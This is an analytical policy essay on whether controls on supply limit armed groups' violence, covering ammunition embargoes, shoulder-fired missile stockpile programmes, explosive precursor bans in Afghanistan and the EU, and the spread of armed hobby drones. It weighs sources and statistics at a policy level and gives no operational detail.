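Rifles last for decades, but each cartridge can be fired only once, so armed groups with plenty of rifles may still depend on regular deliveries of ammunition. Restricting ammunition can therefore limit how much people fire their guns, even if it doesn't reduce the number of guns. The price of cartridges apparently limited how much people fired the FN FAL in Syria.

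The Liberian civil wars are the clearest case. According to Fruchart and colleagues, the factions had small stocks of ammunition and could not fight for long without new shipments. In the war of 1989–96, ammunition shortages coincided with peace talks, and fighting resumed when deliveries did. In August 2003, near the end of the second war, Nigerian peacekeepers seized a shipment for President Charles Taylor's forces within days of arriving in the capital, Monrovia. Taylor left office the same month. But his opponents had continued to receive supplies from their backers at decisive moments in the battle for the city. The embargo probably hastened the end of the war partly because it constrained Taylor's forces more than his opponents.

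Cutting a group's income can limit its purchases in the same way. In 1998 the Security Council banned imports of Angolan diamonds that helped fund the rebel movement UNITA. UNITA's revenues and fighting strength then dropped significantly.

Ammunition also leaks out of official stores. McDougal, Kolbe and colleagues (2018), in *Ammunition leakage from military to civilian markets*, compared quarterly ammunition prices on Haiti's civilian market from July 2004 to July 2012 with records of the ammunition that the UN and the Haitian police had ordered. Official orders measurably lowered the civilian price, which would not have happened if the two supplies were separate. The researchers interpret this as evidence that some of the ammunition reached the civilian market.

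The researchers propose using their model to help estimate the size of the leak. Prices alone can't show whether ammunition leaked, since better-equipped police could also have reduced demand by making people feel safer. If the ammunition did leak, Haiti's official armouries were a point where supply could be controlled, and they were cheaper to watch than the country's coastline.

### Shoulder-fired missiles

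A man-portable air defence system, or MANPADS, is a missile that one person or a small team can carry and fire at a low-flying aircraft. The United States and the Soviet Union introduced such missiles in the 1960s. According to the Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance* (2023), more than 20 states have made about a million of them. The US government estimated in the early 2000s that 500,000 to 750,000 remained, the vast majority in national stockpiles. Killicoat's range of 50 to 100 million Kalashnikov-type rifles works out to about 70 to 200 rifles for every remaining missile.

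Price is a poor explanation for why so few armed groups have portable missiles. Estimates of black-market prices run from a few hundred dollars for a basic model to thousands for an advanced one, so an old missile may cost about the same as the average Kalashnikov in Killicoat's data, $471. Each shot costs far more, however, because a rifle fires thousands of rounds, while a launch tube and its battery are generally good for one missile. *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation* (2019), a RAND study by Zeigler, Hou and colleagues, describes battery life as one of the most significant limits on use. But some batteries have reportedly worked after more than 25 years, and armed groups have found substitutes for those of older models.

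Age also makes other parts fail, and an untrained owner may be unable to use a working missile. *Arsenal Upgrades*, a paper for the Small Arms Survey (Schroeder 2026), reports that dozens of Syrian rebels' missiles were inoperable or malfunctioned. A South Sudanese force once gave several missiles to rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, without training them, and UN investigators concluded that the missiles were of limited use to the rebels. Newer models need less training, however, so lack of training is becoming less of an obstacle.

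Most armed groups that have attacked civil aircraft got their missiles from a foreign government. The United States gave Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters, who shot down an estimated 269 aircraft and helicopters between 1986 and 1989. Many Stingers went missing after the war, despite American efforts to recover them, and some reached the black market.

After terrorists tried to shoot down an airliner with portable missiles at Mombasa, Kenya, in November 2002, the United States stepped up its efforts to keep such missiles out of their hands. Governments negotiated several agreements on export controls and stockpile security, and nearly every government has since endorsed them directly or indirectly. The United States also paid for other countries to destroy missiles that were surplus or badly guarded.

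The effort had destroyed more than 17,000 missiles by September 2005, according to the U.S. Department of State. The aviation news site AINonline (2011) gave a total of more than 32,500 in over 30 countries by August 2011. The department's report *The Interagency MANPADS Task Force* put the total at over 39,000 in 2018, and the figure for April 2021 was nearly 41,000, including some anti-tank missiles. Even if all of them had been anti-aircraft missiles, they would equal only 5% to 8% of the estimated world stock.

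New sales have offset much of that. Between 2010 and 2018, when the programme's total grew by several thousand, Russia alone exported more than 10,000 systems. Its customers included Iraq, Venezuela and Libya, which Zeigler and colleagues class among the less stable countries. The programme may still have removed the missiles armed groups were most likely to obtain, since it concentrated on excess and poorly secured stocks, but the number of missiles destroyed is not enough to establish this.

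Libya lost control of a large stock of portable missiles after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011. RAND's researchers estimated that it had held about 21,000 systems, the most of any highly unstable country. A multinational team found and destroyed 5,000 missiles, but most of the rest are unaccounted for. Libyan weapons of many kinds then spread through the region, despite an embargo that banned exports as well as imports. Some of the missiles may have reached insurgents in Mali, where al-Qaeda's regional branch left behind written instructions for using such weapons. In Iraq, as many as 4,000 portable missiles disappeared from military stores after the 2003 invasion.

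Sudan shows that the export agreements have not stopped states from supplying armed groups. The paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have been fighting the Sudanese army since April 2023. From photographs and videos, Schroeder identified at least eight models of shoulder-fired missile held by the RSF, five of them advanced. No other armed group in the Middle East and North Africa is known to have had so many. One model, the Chinese FN-16, had never been seen outside government control before. Only a handful of countries are known to have imported it, so Schroeder thinks it highly likely that a state supplied the RSF or helped them to get it. The United Arab Emirates has been accused of sending the RSF weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles, through Chad. UN experts found the allegations credible, but the Emirates deny them. Some of the RSF's older missiles came from captured army depots.

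### The record of attacks on civil aircraft

Zeigler and colleagues list 65 attacks on civil aircraft with shoulder-fired missiles between 1973 and 2007, including a few that failed before launch. The attacks killed more than 1,000 people. There were eight in the 1970s, 21 in the 1980s, 29 in the 1990s and seven in the 2000s. The last was in March 2007, when al-Shabaab fighters hit a Belarusian cargo plane after it took off from Mogadishu, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Information on Somali MANPADS*.

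RAND's data end in 2018, but in 2021 the director of the American task force still gave the total as 65. The closest thing to a later case is in Sudan. Shieff (2025), in *Sudan Risk Update*, relays a report that a surface-to-air missile brought down a large cargo plane near Babanusa on 4 November 2025. But the plane belonged to the Sudanese air force. The user-written entry in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Ilyushin Il-76, Tuesday 4 November 2025* gives two causes, a technical malfunction and a hit from an air-defence system that is not shoulder-fired. The previous month, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the Sudanese army shot down a freighter landing at Nyala with 17 RSF members on board.

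The lull after 2007 is too long to be luck. The 65 attacks from 1973 to 2018 average 1.4 a year, and at that steady rate 11 years without one would happen by chance less than once in a million times. Attacks come in clusters, which makes long gaps more likely, but not by enough to explain this one.

The American programme cannot have caused most of the decline, which began before the programme did. Of the 65 attacks, 59 took place during wars, and all but one of those were civil wars. UNITA carried out 22 of them in Angola, and these stopped when the war there ended in 2002, the year before the programme's count of destroyed missiles begins. Another five took place within three months in 1993 in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia. Most of the attacks in the 1990s arose from unresolved Cold War conflicts or the break-up of the Soviet Union.

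Controls also failed to keep the missiles away from armed groups. RAND counted 57 groups that had them or were suspected of having them, and the Small Arms Survey has found reports of illicit missiles in more than 32 countries and territories since 2011. Access alone does not explain the number of attacks, because the looting in Libya and Syria should then have led to more. RAND treats the risk as a combination of capability and intent, and intent seems to have been missing. Groups that have the missiles have mostly wanted to protect themselves from military aircraft, as Syrian rebels did when they shot down a Russian jet in February 2018 and as the RSF have done in Sudan.

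There are also fewer targets in the most dangerous places. Sudan's airspace has been largely closed to civil flights since 2023, so the best-armed group has had few airliners to aim at. Controls may still have helped by leaving fewer missiles to loot and making advanced ones harder to get, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the other factors. *MANPADS* (2026), a position paper from the international airline pilots' federation IFALPA, calls the threat an increasing concern even outside conflict zones, partly because recent wars have trained more people to use the missiles.

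### Guns made at home

Embargoes and stockpile programmes are based on the assumption that weapons are made in factories that some government can supervise. Local production weakens that assumption. The Taliban, for example, could get weapons from illegal workshops along the Afghan–Pakistani border, which an embargo on imports did not affect.

Privately made firearms raise the same problem at the level of a single household. A person who assembles a gun from a kit, or makes parts of it on a 3D printer, may need no arms dealer, export licence or corrupt depot guard. The gun often has no serial number, so the police cannot trace it to a seller. It also never appears in trade statistics, so if people under an embargo replaced some imports with home-made guns, the embargo would look successful in a study of imports even if the number of guns stayed the same. Ammunition remains a control point,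 because most of these guns fire factory-made cartridges that their owners have to keep buying.

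## Improvised explosives: controls on ingredients

A home-made bomb may need nothing from an arms factory, not even cartridges. Armed groups assemble improvised explosive devices close to where they use them. Because the finished weapons are not exported or kept in army stores, embargoes and stockpile programmes do not reach them. Regulators therefore control *precursors*, chemicals that have lawful uses but can also be made into explosives.

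Collett, Ladyman and colleagues (2021) argue in *The use of a predictive threat analysis to propose revisions* that armed groups mostly make their own explosives when secure stockpiles have cut off military and commercial ones. In Yemen, where ordnance was easy to get, over 90% of devices contained military or commercial components, and groups had little reason to make explosives on a large scale. An Afghan general quoted in The Financial Express' *80pc of bombs in Afghan war 'made from banned fertiliser'* said that until 2007 bomb-makers in Afghanistan used ordnance left over from the Soviet occupation of the 1980s. By 2009, chemicals found in fertiliser made up 80% of their materials.

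These chemicals are dual-use goods, and bombs take up a tiny part of the market. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani fertilizer grows both Taliban bombs and Afghan crops*, Pakistan produced about 600,000 tons a year of calcium ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that insurgents used most. Bombs in Afghanistan used about 200 tons of it in 2012, or one ton for every 3,000 produced. Any rule on its sale therefore falls almost entirely on farmers.

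### What a bomb costs

Most published estimates of what these bombs cost come from the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), an office the Pentagon set up in 2006 to counter them. *We Could Take a Lesson from Islamist Militants*, from the Institute for Policy Studies, quotes Spencer Ackerman of *Wired*, who reported JIEDDO's estimate that the average cost of the cheaper kinds fell from $1,125 in 2006 to $265 in 2009. JIEDDO's figures for Afghanistan in 2012, given in a news report reproduced on the blog Isegoria, were about $416 for the average fertiliser bomb and up to $19,593 for a vehicle bomb driven by a suicide attacker. A 2011 radio report from Wyoming Public Media put the cost of a home-made bomb at only about $30, roughly the price it quoted for a bag of fertiliser.

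The rise from $265 to $416 is not evidence that controls made bombs more expensive, since the two averages may cover different kinds of bomb and different countries. In the 2012 estimate, fertiliser accounted for less than a fifth of the $416, so doubling its price would have made the bomb less than 20% more expensive. JIEDDO's budget in 2011, for comparison, was $2.8 billion. Controls on ingredients were unlikely to make bombs too expensive for insurgents, so they had to make the ingredients hard to find, or at least hard to move.

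### The Afghan fertiliser ban

On 21 January 2010 Afghan President Hamid Karzai signed a decree banning the import, production, transport, use, sale and storage of ammonium nitrate fertiliser. Farmers had a month to hand in what they had. The government expected the ban to make it harder for the Taliban to replenish their supplies, according to the Associated Press' *Afghanistan bans fertilizer chemical used in bombs*. Mary Beth Goodman, a State Department adviser, described the decree's terms to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that November (*Jamming the IED Assembly Line*, 2011). Mining and construction companies could still apply for permits, but the government had not issued any, so Afghan and foreign troops could seize ammonium nitrate in any form.

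Ten months later Senator Bob Casey, who chaired the hearing, said bombings and casualties had kept rising. Bombs had killed 190 American troops in the first nine months of the year. He blamed smuggling, above all from Pakistan. Afghanistan made almost no fertiliser. Two Pakistani plants, in Multan and Lahore, could meet all of Pakistan's demand, but Pakistan had still imported ammonium nitrate fertiliser from five other countries in 2009. Goodman thought traders might have legally sent the surplus on to Afghanistan.

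The border was too long to close, but there were only two factories to watch. The Multan plant belonged to the Fatima Group, the region's largest fertiliser manufacturer. As The Christian Science Monitor recounts, Congress threatened in 2011 to withhold $700 million in aid to Pakistan, and the company then agreed to sell its fertiliser in distinctively coloured bags that customs officers could recognise. In 2012 Pentagon officials told Congress they had traced the chemical in the bombs to Fatima, which was planning a factory in Indiana with $1.3 billion in state bonds. Indiana withdrew the bonds. Fatima stopped distributing its fertiliser in the two Pakistani provinces that border Afghanistan and recalled stock from 228 dealers. The Pentagon also wanted it to dye the product, so that smugglers could not pass it off as soap powder, and to develop a version that would be harder to misuse. Fatima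 said it had a much less explosive formula but gave no details.

Customs services also began to cooperate. The State Department and the Department of Homeland Security helped to launch Operation Global Shield, in which the World Customs Organization, Interpol and the UN drugs office monitor trade in 14 precursors. In May 2013 JIEDDO's deputy director, Brigadier General Robert Walters, told a symposium in Pakistan that the country was doing better, five months after his chief had criticised its performance before the Senate. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Walters credited patrols in the border areas and Fatima's improved tracking of its product.

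American officials said that fertiliser seizures by troops in Afghanistan more than doubled in the first seven months of 2012 compared with the same months of 2011, according to HeraldNet's *Fertilizer smuggled into Afghanistan for bombs*. But the number of fertiliser bombs was also rising, and was on course to pass 2011's record.

Bomb-makers then began replacing fertiliser with potassium chlorate, a common industrial chemical. StrategyPage's *Why Potassium Chlorate Matters* (2013), an article on a military commentary site, reports that fertiliser's share of roadside bombs fell from nearly 80% to 47% within a few years. Bomb-makers used potassium chlorate in 13% of bombs in 2011, 23% in 2012 and 45% in 2013. Walters confirmed the direction of the change, though he said in May 2013 that fertiliser was still the most common ingredient.

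### Reading the Afghan figures

Officials quoted seizures more than any other figure, but the published totals for 2012 do not agree. The Christian Science Monitor reports that coalition forces seized 140 tons that year. StrategyPage's *Fertilizer Bombs In Afghanistan* (2012) gives an average of 60 tons a month for NATO and Afghan forces together, or 540 tons by the end of September. Yet Dawn relays an American estimate that a total of about 200 tonnes of fertiliser was smuggled from Pakistan in 2012, and Casey cited a newspaper report of 85 tons crossing in a single night in 2010. These sources support only the conclusion that seizures rose steeply.

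How much the seizures hurt the insurgents depends on which figures are right. On the Monitor's figures, troops caught about 40% of the fertiliser meant for bombs, so insurgents had to buy 1.7 tons for every ton they used. Because fertiliser was less than a fifth of a bomb's cost, replacing the seized share would have raised that cost by about an eighth. If troops instead seized 60 tons a month all year and bombs still used 200 tons, they caught nearly 80%, and the cost rose by about two-thirds. The smaller increase would hardly have mattered to the insurgents, but the larger one might have changed how they planned.

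Seizures also rise for reasons unconnected with success. An official quoted in CSBA's *U.S., Afghan Seizures Make Bombmaking Harder* attributed the increase to better border patrols, more American troops, intercepted communications and tips from insurgents. The tonnage therefore depends on both how hard troops were looking and how much fertiliser there was to find. The official quoted by HeraldNet described record seizures and record bombings as directly related, both being a matter of supply.

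The number of attacks is a more direct measure of what the ban was meant to achieve, but it is no easier to interpret. Stars and Stripes' *Casualties down but IED attacks continue with cheap materials* gives 3,014 bomb attacks in Afghanistan in 2007 and 16,689 in 2011, and reports that officials expected at least as many in 2012. The Pentagon later counted 14,500 for 2012, which is 13% below the 2011 figure if the two counts use the same definition, but 56% above 2009, the last year before the ban. Troop numbers also changed over these years. More soldiers on patrol meant more targets and more bombs found, and by late 2012 there were 33,000 fewer American troops in the country. The attack counts therefore do not prove that the ban failed after 2010 or that the pressure on Fatima caused the fall in 2012.

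The ban covered all of Afghanistan from the same day, so no part of the country was left for comparison. Fatima's withdrawal from the border provinces came closer to an experiment, because a researcher could have compared districts that depended on smuggling routes from those provinces with districts supplied another way, before and after the withdrawal. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how many bombs insurgents would have planted if fertiliser had stayed legal.

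The change of ingredient is better evidence, because most other influences on the war would have affected both kinds of bomb alike. More troops or an unusually long fighting season should raise the number of both fertiliser and chlorate bombs, but would not obviously change the ratio between them. The ratio of fertiliser to chlorate bombs fell from roughly six to one in 2011, if fertiliser was then still near 80%, to about one to one in 2013. Something made fertiliser less attractive relative to chlorate, and the controls are the most likely cause.

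Prices support that reading, although the sources conflict on them too. StrategyPage describes potassium chlorate as the more expensive chemical, while JIEDDO's figures on Isegoria put it at less than a third of the price of ammonium nitrate in Afghanistan. They could both be right at different times. An Afghan agriculture official told the Monitor that calcium ammonium nitrate had been cheaper than urea, another fertiliser, before the ban, but had since become too expensive and disappeared from the cities. The ban apparently raised the price of one ingredient and led buyers to switch to another. A fall in fertiliser's share of bombs from 80% to 47% could mean about 40% fewer fertiliser bombs with no change in the total number of bombs.

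StrategyPage is more optimistic. It reports that bombs caused 60% of NATO deaths in Afghanistan in 2009 and a declining share afterwards, and partly credits restrictions on raw materials for the decline. That share also depends on how many soldiers died in other ways, and on armour, jammers and clearance teams, which were improving in the same years.

Farmers also blamed the ban for smaller harvests. In *Fertiliser Ban Hits Afghan Farmers*, Safi (2011) interviewed growers in Kapisa province. One said his output of dried plums had dropped from 420 kilograms a year to 70, and another said his wheat harvest had fallen from 11 tons to four. The head of the provincial agriculture department disputed that the ban was responsible and suggested pests were the cause. Goodman had told the Senate that neither Afghan nor Pakistani farmers used the fertiliser widely, but a researcher at Pakistan's fertiliser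 centre told the Monitor that the Pakistani ban in the border areas had devastated farmers there, because urea works poorly on dry land. One Kapisa farmer believed that Afghanistan's foreign allies wanted to take away his livelihood and force him into war. A village elder compared the ban to the outlawing of opium poppies, which had also come without a workable alternative. A control on supply that angers farmers in a contested province may make more people willing to plant bombs, or to look away when others do.

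### Northern Ireland and the National Academies study

The Provisional IRA had made the same kind of switch in an earlier conflict. As the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted individual chemicals, the group changed its tactics and went on causing as much damage as before. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) relies heavily on this case. A committee of 13 specialists wrote the report at the request of the US Department of Homeland Security, which wanted to know how to keep precursors from bomb-makers without disrupting lawful trade. American policy at the time was leaning towards a programme for ammonium nitrate alone.

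The committee rejected that approach. It blamed the failure in Northern Ireland on a strategy that responded narrowly to particular circumstances, one chemical at a time. Many chemicals can be used to make a bomb, so a bomb-maker does not depend on any one of them. A regulator who restricts a chemical after an attack is responding to what the bomb-maker used last time, and the announcement also alerts the people the restriction is meant to stop.

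The study's second recommendation was therefore to control several chemicals together. The committee sorted 28 precursors into three priority groups, based on the kinds of bomb each suited, whether bomb-makers had used it before, and whether it depended on other listed chemicals. It put one product in the top group because it expected bomb-makers to start using it, although there was no record of them using it in that form. It also warned that the ranking would go out of date, because any lower-ranked chemical could become a priority once those above it grew scarce.

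Controlling more chemicals inconveniences more people, so it matters where in the supply chain the controls go. Existing American rules, divided among several federal agencies, covered imports, factories, storage and bulk transport. They reflected a concern with large vehicle bombs, like the one that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Bombs that a person carries need less material, and people can buy small amounts in shops. The committee found little oversight of retail sales, and the least online, where the seller never meets the buyer and nobody adds up purchases from different sellers. Even manufacturers did not always know how their products reached retailers. None of the ammonium nitrate producers sold to the makers of a certain type of consumer kit, yet kits containing the chemical were on sale.

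The study describes four options for controlling sales to private buyers. A ban would stop the public from buying certain chemicals above a set amount or strength. Licensing would require buyers to get a permit first, which might involve a background check and proof of a legitimate need. A registry would allow sales to anyone who showed identification and signed for the purchase. The fourth option, which the committee called "business as usual plus", would add no new restriction and would rely on outreach to shops, staff training and reports of suspicious purchases. Those measures are voluntary in much of American industry, but the committee pointed out that a law could require them and that any of the other three options could include them.

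The National Academies committee did not choose among the four. It said that each needed a fuller analysis of costs and benefits and might not prove worthwhile. It also acknowledged limits to what any of them could achieve. A substantial majority of recorded explosives incidents in the United States involved commercial explosives, gunpowder or pyrotechnic material, which people could often buy legally, so rules on precursors would not affect them. In its preface, the committee conceded that the threat would remain as long as such powders were readily available. Terrorists who could not make a bomb might also use a knife, a gun or a car instead.

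The restrictions in Northern Ireland may have stopped some people even though the damage stayed steady, because that damage came from an organised group with years of experience. A newcomer acting alone, with no colleagues to find and test a substitute, would find it much harder to replace a restricted ingredient than the Provisional IRA or the Taliban did. Controls on ingredients may work best against people who give up and so never appear in the statistics.

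### The European rules

The European Union has tried most of these options at once. A regulation adopted in 2013 and applied from September 2014 restricted the public's access to selected precursors and required sellers to report suspicious transactions, thefts and disappearances. It let each member state choose between a ban, a licence and a registry.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2018) reviewed the results of the rules it would replace. The amount of precursors on public sale had fallen, and member states were recording more reports of suspicious transactions. But terrorists had used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, and Manchester and London in 2017, all after the rules took effect. Would-be buyers reportedly went to countries with looser rules, or to online sellers, who did not always apply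 the rules. Companies could buy chemicals they had no professional need for. Bomb-makers were also changing their recipes, at least partly to get round the restrictions. The Commission was especially critical of registries, and concluded that recording a sale did not deter or prevent criminals from buying.

Like the Afghan seizures, the rise in reports is ambiguous, since it could reflect an increase in suspicious buyers or in shop assistants who knew what to look for. The National Academies committee, which had sent members to Europe, read the early evidence as showing that the rules helped the authorities to investigate and caused some difficulties for industry and users. If bomb-makers switch to another chemical, the help to investigators lasts better than the benefit of making the first chemical scarce, provided that the substitute is also on the list of chemicals that sellers must report.

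The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* replaced the first set of rules and has applied since February 2021. Members of the public cannot buy restricted chemicals above set strengths unless their country issues licences, and for some chemicals no licence may exceed an upper limit. Sellers, including online marketplaces, must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The new rules are more uniform than the old ones but still differ between countries. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 17 of the 28 states, counting Norway, as having a ban and eight as having a licensing regime for at least some chemicals. For Austria, Germany and Spain, it cites only the national law.

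Researchers can learn little from comparing countries that ban an ingredient with countries that license it, because bombings are rare and a buyer in a country with a ban can try a neighboring country.

The Commission set up a programme in 2020 to monitor the regulation's results, and the regulation set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for an evaluation. A public consultation ran from March to June 2025. It covered the scale of the threat from alternative precursors and how to control them, among other subjects listed in the European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*. The review was still under way on 26 February 2026, according to the European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), the EU's new counter-terrorism agenda. The agenda also cites a separate evaluation, which found that unauthorised people could easily obtain powerful fireworks meant for professionals, a possible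 substitute for restricted precursors.

*ProtectEU* also has the most recent figures on attacks. Terrorist incidents in the EU rose from 57 in 2019 to 120 in 2023, then fell to 58 in 2024. These totals cover every kind of attack, so they do not measure the effect of rules on chemicals, and the 2019 regulation would look like a success or a failure depending on the year chosen. The Commission's examples of attacks with home-made explosives are slightly more informative. They run from Paris to a bombing in Lyon in 2019, and include none since the new rules began to apply. However, the Commission does not claim that the list is complete, and terrorism in Europe has changed in other ways. Lone attackers and small cells now carry out most attacks, and the Commission names knives and vehicles among their cheap and unsophisticated methods. The rules may have pushed some of these attackers away from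 explosives, but others may never have considered using a bomb.

### Tracing components to their suppliers

Investigators can also trace parts from recovered bombs back to the companies that sold them. Jessica Davis, who writes a newsletter on threat intelligence, reports that about 50 businesses in 20 countries were in the supply chain for Islamic State's bomb components. The group's procurement network, which used front companies, also bought drone equipment.

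The 50 companies were spread across 20 countries, so no single government could have cut off the supply by regulating its own firms. Front companies hid the real customer from sellers, as forged end-user certificates do in the arms trade. Requiring private buyers to have a licence would not have stopped the front companies, because they bought as businesses. The Commission found the same weakness in the EU's first rules.

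Tracing depends on marks that connect an object to a sale, and bulk chemicals often have none. In March 2010 police in Lahore found 6,600 pounds of ammonium nitrate hidden in a fruit market and arrested three men, whom investigators linked to suicide bombings that had killed more than 50 people. In remarks that Casey read to the Senate, the senior officer on the case said his men could have found the middlemen if manufacturers had been required to print a tracking number on each bag.

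## Hobby drones: how they spread and what controls did

Shop-bought drones, unlike most bags of fertiliser, have serial numbers that investigators can trace to a seller. Partly for this reason, the Islamic State's drone programme is the best-documented case of an armed group buying a dual-use good in bulk. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) reconstructs the programme from court exhibits, company records, press reports and the histories of recovered aircraft.

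### The Islamic State's supply chain

Two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, used technology companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain as fronts. Between October 2014 and August 2015 they bought drone parts and related electronics from at least nine companies in the United States and Canada, usually through PayPal. Sujan ordered under invented names such as "Peter Soren". On 24 March 2015 he placed the same $1,376 order with one company twelve times. Some sellers shipped the goods directly to Sanliurfa, a Turkish town about an hour's drive from a Syrian border town that the Islamic State held. The purchases appear to have been legal.

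Two of the orders Rassler describes failed. One company cancelled a sale of ten GPS bug detectors because it would ship only to the address on the buyer's PayPal account, and Turkish authorities held a parcel of ten rocket flight computers and returned it to the seller.

In December 2015 a drone strike in Syria killed Sujan, and police in Britain, Bangladesh and the United States arrested people connected with the brothers. Sobuj then set up a new company in Spain. According to Spanish police, it used the same suppliers and sent drones to the Islamic State until his arrest in September 2017.

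The bombing campaign began after the first arrests. In October 2016 a bomb hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers. By the spring of 2017 the group was using modified quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) to make 60 to more than 100 bombing runs a month in Iraq and Syria. Military officials believed these bombs killed more than a dozen people in all. Injuries were far more common, and a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital was receiving at least ten drone casualties a day.

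The Islamic State spent only thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, but it also had resources that money could not quickly buy: control of cities with factories, captured explosives, and a central committee that set standards for its weapons workshops. Drone crews filled in four-page forms with checks to make before and after each flight. Some date from 2015, so the group prepared for at least a year before its drones killed anyone.

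### Counting the spread

*What's driving conflict today* (2025) gives the widest count of later users. It comes from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), which records violent incidents around the world, largely from news and local reports. By December 2025, ACLED had identified 469 armed groups, from insurgents to gangs, that had used drones in an attack at least once in the previous five years. Of these, 58 first did so in 2025, and groups used drones in at least 17 countries that year.

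ACLED describes the growth since 2020 as exponential, but its figures suggest that new groups are now joining more slowly. The other 411 groups started using drones before 2025, at a rate of roughly 80 to 100 a year, depending on whether 2020 counts as a full year. Each group counts once in the total, whether it is a gang that dropped one grenade in 2021 or an army-sized movement that flies drones every day. A militia that splits counts as two groups if both halves keep flying them.

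Counts of attacks are more informative, though they too depend on who is counting. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives two series for drone attacks by Colombian armed groups:

| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 1 | 38 | 149 |
| Colombian defence ministry | 0 | 61 | 333 |

Both series rise steeply, but the ministry's total was 1.6 times ACLED's in 2024 (61 against 38) and 2.2 times in 2025. Definitions explain part of the difference. *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a paper by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), describes the ministry's 61 as "effective attacks" and also gives 119 officially reported incidents for 2024.

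Colombia's armed groups were using drones before 2023, although the table makes the practice look new that year. Soldiers stopped two drones carrying explosives in Tumaco in 2019, and UNMAS observes that media coverage in 2024 and 2025 led some people to think the practice was recent. More coverage also means that more attacks are entered in databases. Drones carry cameras and groups publish the footage, so a drone strike is more likely to be recorded than a mortar round fired at the same police post.

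Better reporting is unlikely to account for all of the growth. Even if ACLED had recorded only one in four attacks in 2024 and one in two in 2025, the real number would have nearly doubled, from 152 to 298. ACLED also recorded attacks in 41 municipalities in 2025, up from 12 the year before.

The figures for harm are less reliable. UNMAS says drones caused a rise in Colombian military casualties from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025. But the ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, so the totals must include casualties from other weapons.

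Drone attacks in Colombia continued to increase in 2026, reaching 318 by 1 October according to the Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia's Defences* (2026). If that count follows the ministry's definition, the annual rate was about 28% above 2025's, a much smaller rise than from 2024 to 2025.

Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* cites an ACLED total of about 670 armed-drone events in the region since 2018, more than 72% of them between January 2025 and 21 August 2026. The two Colombian figures for 2025 and 2026 add up to 651, almost as many as ACLED's total for the whole region over more than eight years, so numbers from different sources should not be joined into one trend. Start dates can also mislead. The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026) reports ACLED's finding that criminal groups in Mexico first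 used armed drones in 2021, but Mexican authorities had arrested four men with a bomb-carrying drone in October 2017.

In West Africa the main user is JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. JNIM made 187 drone attacks between September 2023 and mid-November 2026, according to ACLED data reported in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Attacks by Malian separatists, now called the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), bring the total to 235 across four countries. At its peak, the Islamic State made that many attacks in two to four months.

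Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, reported at least 17 JNIM drone attacks by October 2025. If both figures were complete, JNIM would have made 170 attacks in the following 13 months. The earlier figure was probably well short of the real number, though analysts agree that the group stepped up its use of drones in 2026.

The attacks in these counts range from trivial to devastating. JNIM dropped two bombs on a rival militia in its first attack, in September 2023, but neither exploded. In May 2025 Islamic State fighters attacked army positions at Eknewan, in Niger, with one-way drones and killed 64 soldiers.

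### How much price explains

Kalashnikov prices differed greatly between countries. Hobby drones sell through international websites, so their price varies much less. This makes it easier to separate price from other causes of their spread.

Price alone does not explain when armed groups began attacking with drones. Quadcopters were already cheap and widely available when the Islamic State began bombing with them in 2016. JNIM first attacked with a drone seven years later, and the Islamic State's West African branch did so in December 2024, by Dass's account. Al-Shabaab flew drones to coordinate and film an assault on an American base in Kenya in January 2020 but had still not attacked with an armed one by October 2025, so the price of a drone cannot have been what held it back.

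The availability of drones does not explain where attacks happen, since someone in Tennessee can buy much the same drone as a guerrilla in south-western Colombia. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) lists recent extremist plots involving drones in the United States, Australia and Belgium. The number of such plots has risen sharply in five years, but most of those it describes ended in arrests. Colombian groups have explosives, experienced bomb-makers and remote areas to practise in. Using a drone as a weapon is far harder in Tennessee because a plotter there has to find all of these without attracting the police.

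Price matters more for drones that can be used only once. In an invented example, a $1,000 quadcopter drops bombs on 20 flights before it is lost, so each attack costs $50. A one-way drone that explodes on impact costs $400. Halving both prices saves $25 per attack with the quadcopter and $200 with the one-way drone.

The war in Ukraine made one-way drones cheap and plentiful. Most are *first-person-view* (FPV) drones, which the pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage report in CTC Sentinel (2025) that by March 2024 the Ukrainian army was buying at least 50,000 a month for a few hundred dollars each. Cheaper FPV drones may well have helped the FLA, and JNIM has used more one-way drones in 2026.

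One-way drones cannot explain the surge in Latin America. Experts told Amaya that organised criminals there were not known to have used them. UNMAS likewise describes Colombian groups' bombs as released by remote control, the method the Islamic State showed in a propaganda video in January 2017.

### Teachers, sponsors and imitation

That video and others like it have been free to watch ever since, and some groups copied what they showed. Iraqi government units were among the first, and the Mexican arrests of October 2017 suggest that criminals were interested too. But watching was not enough, or most of the spread would have come by 2018 or 2019. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage call the years from 2018 to 2024 a plateau, in which many groups took up the Islamic State's methods but few improved on them.

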